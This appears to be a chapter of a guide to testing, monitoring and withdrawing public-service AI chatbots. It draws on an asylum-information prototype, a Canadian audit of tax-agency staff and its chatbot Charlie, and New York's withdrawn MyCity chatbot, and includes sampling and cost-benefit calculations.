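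Cole's *Navigating Humanitarian AI* describes a prototype that the Refugee Solidarity Network, a New York non-profit, built between October 2023 and January 2024. It answered questions about asylum in Turkey from more than 120 vetted question-answer pairs, with separate sets for Syrians and for everyone else because the rules for the two groups differ. The team wrote its own test questions in eight languages and judged the answers informally, so there are no rates to report.

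One test question was what to do if an asylum application is rejected. The prototype replied that the person had fifteen days to appeal, under a procedure normally used for people in administrative detention, and gave the number of a detention hotline. The user had not mentioned detention. Cole considers the answer factually correct but out of context, and doubts that a human expert would have given it. An automatic check of each claim against the passages would probably have approved it, so catching this kind of mistake requires a reviewer who knows the procedure.

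The prototype did well when someone asked how long the asylum process takes. It replied that its materials did not say and suggested a legal aid organisation. It did this less often in Somali and Sorani Kurdish, where its grammar was also worse. Cole suspects that poor translations of the source texts may be partly to blame. These models are nearly three years old, but it is easy to test for both problems by asking questions that leave out a decisive fact and repeating the unanswerable questions in the least common languages.

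### An audit of people and a chatbot

Human advisers make mistakes too, and a chatbot's error rate is hard to judge without theirs. Between February and May 2025, auditors made 167 calls to Canada's tax agency and asked general questions. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) gives these results for the agency's staff:

| Subject | Accurate answers | Complete answers |
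|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% |

Staff often gave true but incomplete answers, as the chatbots did in other tests. Many callers never reached an agent. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada reports that 10.4 million of the 32.2 million calls in 2024–25 got through to one, though many people call more than once.

The auditors also put six questions to Charlie, the agency's chatbot. It answered two accurately, while other public AI tools answered five. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*, the Auditor General, Karen Hogan, explains that Charlie held only general information on personal income tax and had trouble with questions about business taxes. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) notes that Charlie was also a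 rule-based program and did not generate its answers.

Six questions are too few for a reliable comparison. Charlie got two of the six right, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 78%. The other tools got five right, so theirs could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%. The result does not show that chatbots in general are better or worse than staff, but it does show the value of asking a service's chatbot, its staff and free competing tools the same questions.

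The Canada Revenue Agency's own reviews found 94% of answers accurate. In its notes for the parliamentary committee, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), the agency explains that about 80% of calls concern a caller's own file and that staff handle these better than general questions. If the 94% covers all reviewed calls, this cannot be the whole explanation, because even with every answer about a personal file correct and 56% of the general answers correct, the total would be only 91%. In its opening remarks, however, the agency seems to apply the 94% only to questions about personal files, in which case the 94% and the 56% do not conflict. Either way, a single average hid the service's worst results. A town could make the same mistake by averaging its chatbot's accuracy on opening hours with its accuracy on asylum deadlines.

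The agency also reported that 77% of callers were satisfied. The auditors found that the figure came from surveys of fewer than 2% of answered calls and left out everyone who never reached an agent.

The Canada Revenue Agency has replaced the scripted version of Charlie with generative AI. Tests before the release suggested that the new version was about 90% accurate, according to Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot*, but the agency could not say exactly how many answers had been correct since then.

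### The MyCity chatbot in New York

Journalists found the mistakes in New York City's MyCity chatbot. The city launched it in October 2023 to help business owners with city rules, and promised trusted information from more than 2,000 web pages. In March 2024 two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, published the results of their own test. The chatbot's answers had wrongly indicated that employers could take a share of workers' tips, shops could refuse cash and landlords could reject tenants with housing vouchers. The first two practices are illegal in the city, and the third is illegal in nearly all cases.

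The city kept the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams said the team would fix the problems, and one of his advisers compared it to early online maps, which had improved with time. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* reports that the page now carried a clearer warning not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. But when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. It also gave different answers to the same question about withholding rent. The city later improved some answers and appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would accept.

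A member of the transition team for the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had read the reporting and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. In January 2026 Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

Twenty-two months had passed since the first report of illegal advice. The city may have fixed many of the errors by then, but it doesn't seem to have published an error rate, or the rate above which it would withdraw the service. Without these figures, outsiders couldn't tell whether the service had improved as promised.

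### Monitoring after launch

In its guidance, the Government of Canada (2026) tells teams to monitor public AI help services over time. AI Answers builds scoring by subject experts into the system instead of adding an audit after launch (FWD50, *Build experts into AI. Don't bolt audits on*, 2026). The experts' reviews also helped departments find problems on their websites, including outdated instructions for submitting forms, gaps and unclear text.

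A purely random sample of answers will contain few of the dangerous ones. If a chatbot gives 2,000 answers a month and 3% of them concern asylum or residence deadlines, a random sample of 200 will include about six of these. It makes more sense to review all 60, plus 150 of the rest. The operator then has to weight the results. If 10% of the deadline answers and 4% of the others are wrong, the overall error rate is

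$$0.03 \times 10\% + 0.97 \times 4\% \approx 4.2\%$$

Simply adding up the mistakes in both groups would give 12 out of 210, or 5.7%. Refusals need a separate sample, in which a reviewer looks for the answer by hand.

Sampling will still miss rare mistakes, so users, counsellors and staff need an easy way to report them. A useful incident report contains the question, the answer, the language, the date, the passages the model received and the versions of the model and the pages. Without the passages, nobody can tell whether the search or the model failed. Cole warns that free-form chats make it hard to both evaluate a service and protect its users' privacy, and recommends anonymous data. The operator can remove names and numbers from a report and keep the rest.

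Public records of incidents help operators learn from each other. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents, for example, has an entry on MyCity, *NYC MyCity Chatbot Gives Dangerous, Illegal Advice to Businesses* (2024), but the errors had already reached the press by then. A counselling centre that notices a chatbot has given three people the same wrong deadline could report the error much earlier, if it knows whom to contact.

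### Retesting after a change

An operator should repeat its tests whenever it changes the model, the prompt, the search or the translation software. It should compare the old and new versions question by question, because two versions with the same average score can make different mistakes. If both versions answer 450 of 500 questions correctly, the new one may still fail on 30 that the old one got right, and if those include questions about appeal deadlines, the update has made the service worse.

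The most serious questions need several test runs, since a model can answer the same question differently. If a wrong deadline appears in one reply out of ten, a single run has a 10% chance of catching it, while twenty runs have an 88% chance.

When the law changes, an operator needs to update the reference answers as well as the pages, or an automatic judge will mark correct new answers as wrong. When the Canadian government presented its budget on 4 November 2025, the AI Answers team added special instructions for the finance ministry within the hour, then tested questions as soon as the budget pages appeared. According to the government, every public question about the announcement got a clear and accurate answer. Most reforms come with more warning than a budget. For Germany's asylum reform of 12 June 2026, for example, an operator could have prepared the old and new reference answers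 beforehand and run the tests on 11 and 12 June.

### When to switch a service off

The operator should decide before launch what would make it withdraw the service, because it will be reluctant to do so once it has spent the money and announced the chatbot to the public. Often it need only withdraw a part:

| What the operator finds | What it can do |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer about a deadline, residence status or safety that staff can reproduce | Stop automatic answers on that topic the same day, and show the official page and a contact |
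| Far more errors in one language | Offer only links and referrals in that language until a new test succeeds |
| Pages that a reform has overtaken, or an index that no longer updates | Remove the affected pages from the search |
| An error rate that stays above the agreed limit after repairs, or no staff to review answers | Switch off the whole chatbot |

The earlier rule for when to answer a question can also help to set the limit. If $A$ is the share of questions with an accurate answer and $W$ the share with a wrong one, a chatbot does more good than refusing everything when

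$$A(b + r) > W(c - r)$$

where $b$ is again the benefit of a right answer, $c$ the cost of a wrong one and $r$ the cost of a refusal. Take GOV.UK Chat's 79% and 9%, and treat every inaccurate answer as a wrong one, which is harsh on partial answers. With $b = 1$, $c = 10$ and $r = 0.5$, the left side is about 119 and the right side about 86, so the chatbot is worth running. For missed appeals, with $c = 40$, the right side rises to about 356, and the operator should send people to the helpline instead. If there is no helpline and $r$ is 4, the balance tips back, 395 to 324. An operator that wants to withdraw answers about appeals should therefore first make sure that somebody can take the questions.

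When a chatbot closes, users need to know where to go instead. New York's page announced that the "beta test has ended" and directed visitors to the city's main website. For newcomers, the notice should be in every language the chatbot offered and name an office or helpline for urgent questions. It should also describe any serious mistakes the operator has found and give the dates when the chatbot made them. An operator that doesn't store names cannot warn users who received a wrong deadline, but some of them may return to the page while there is still time to appeal.
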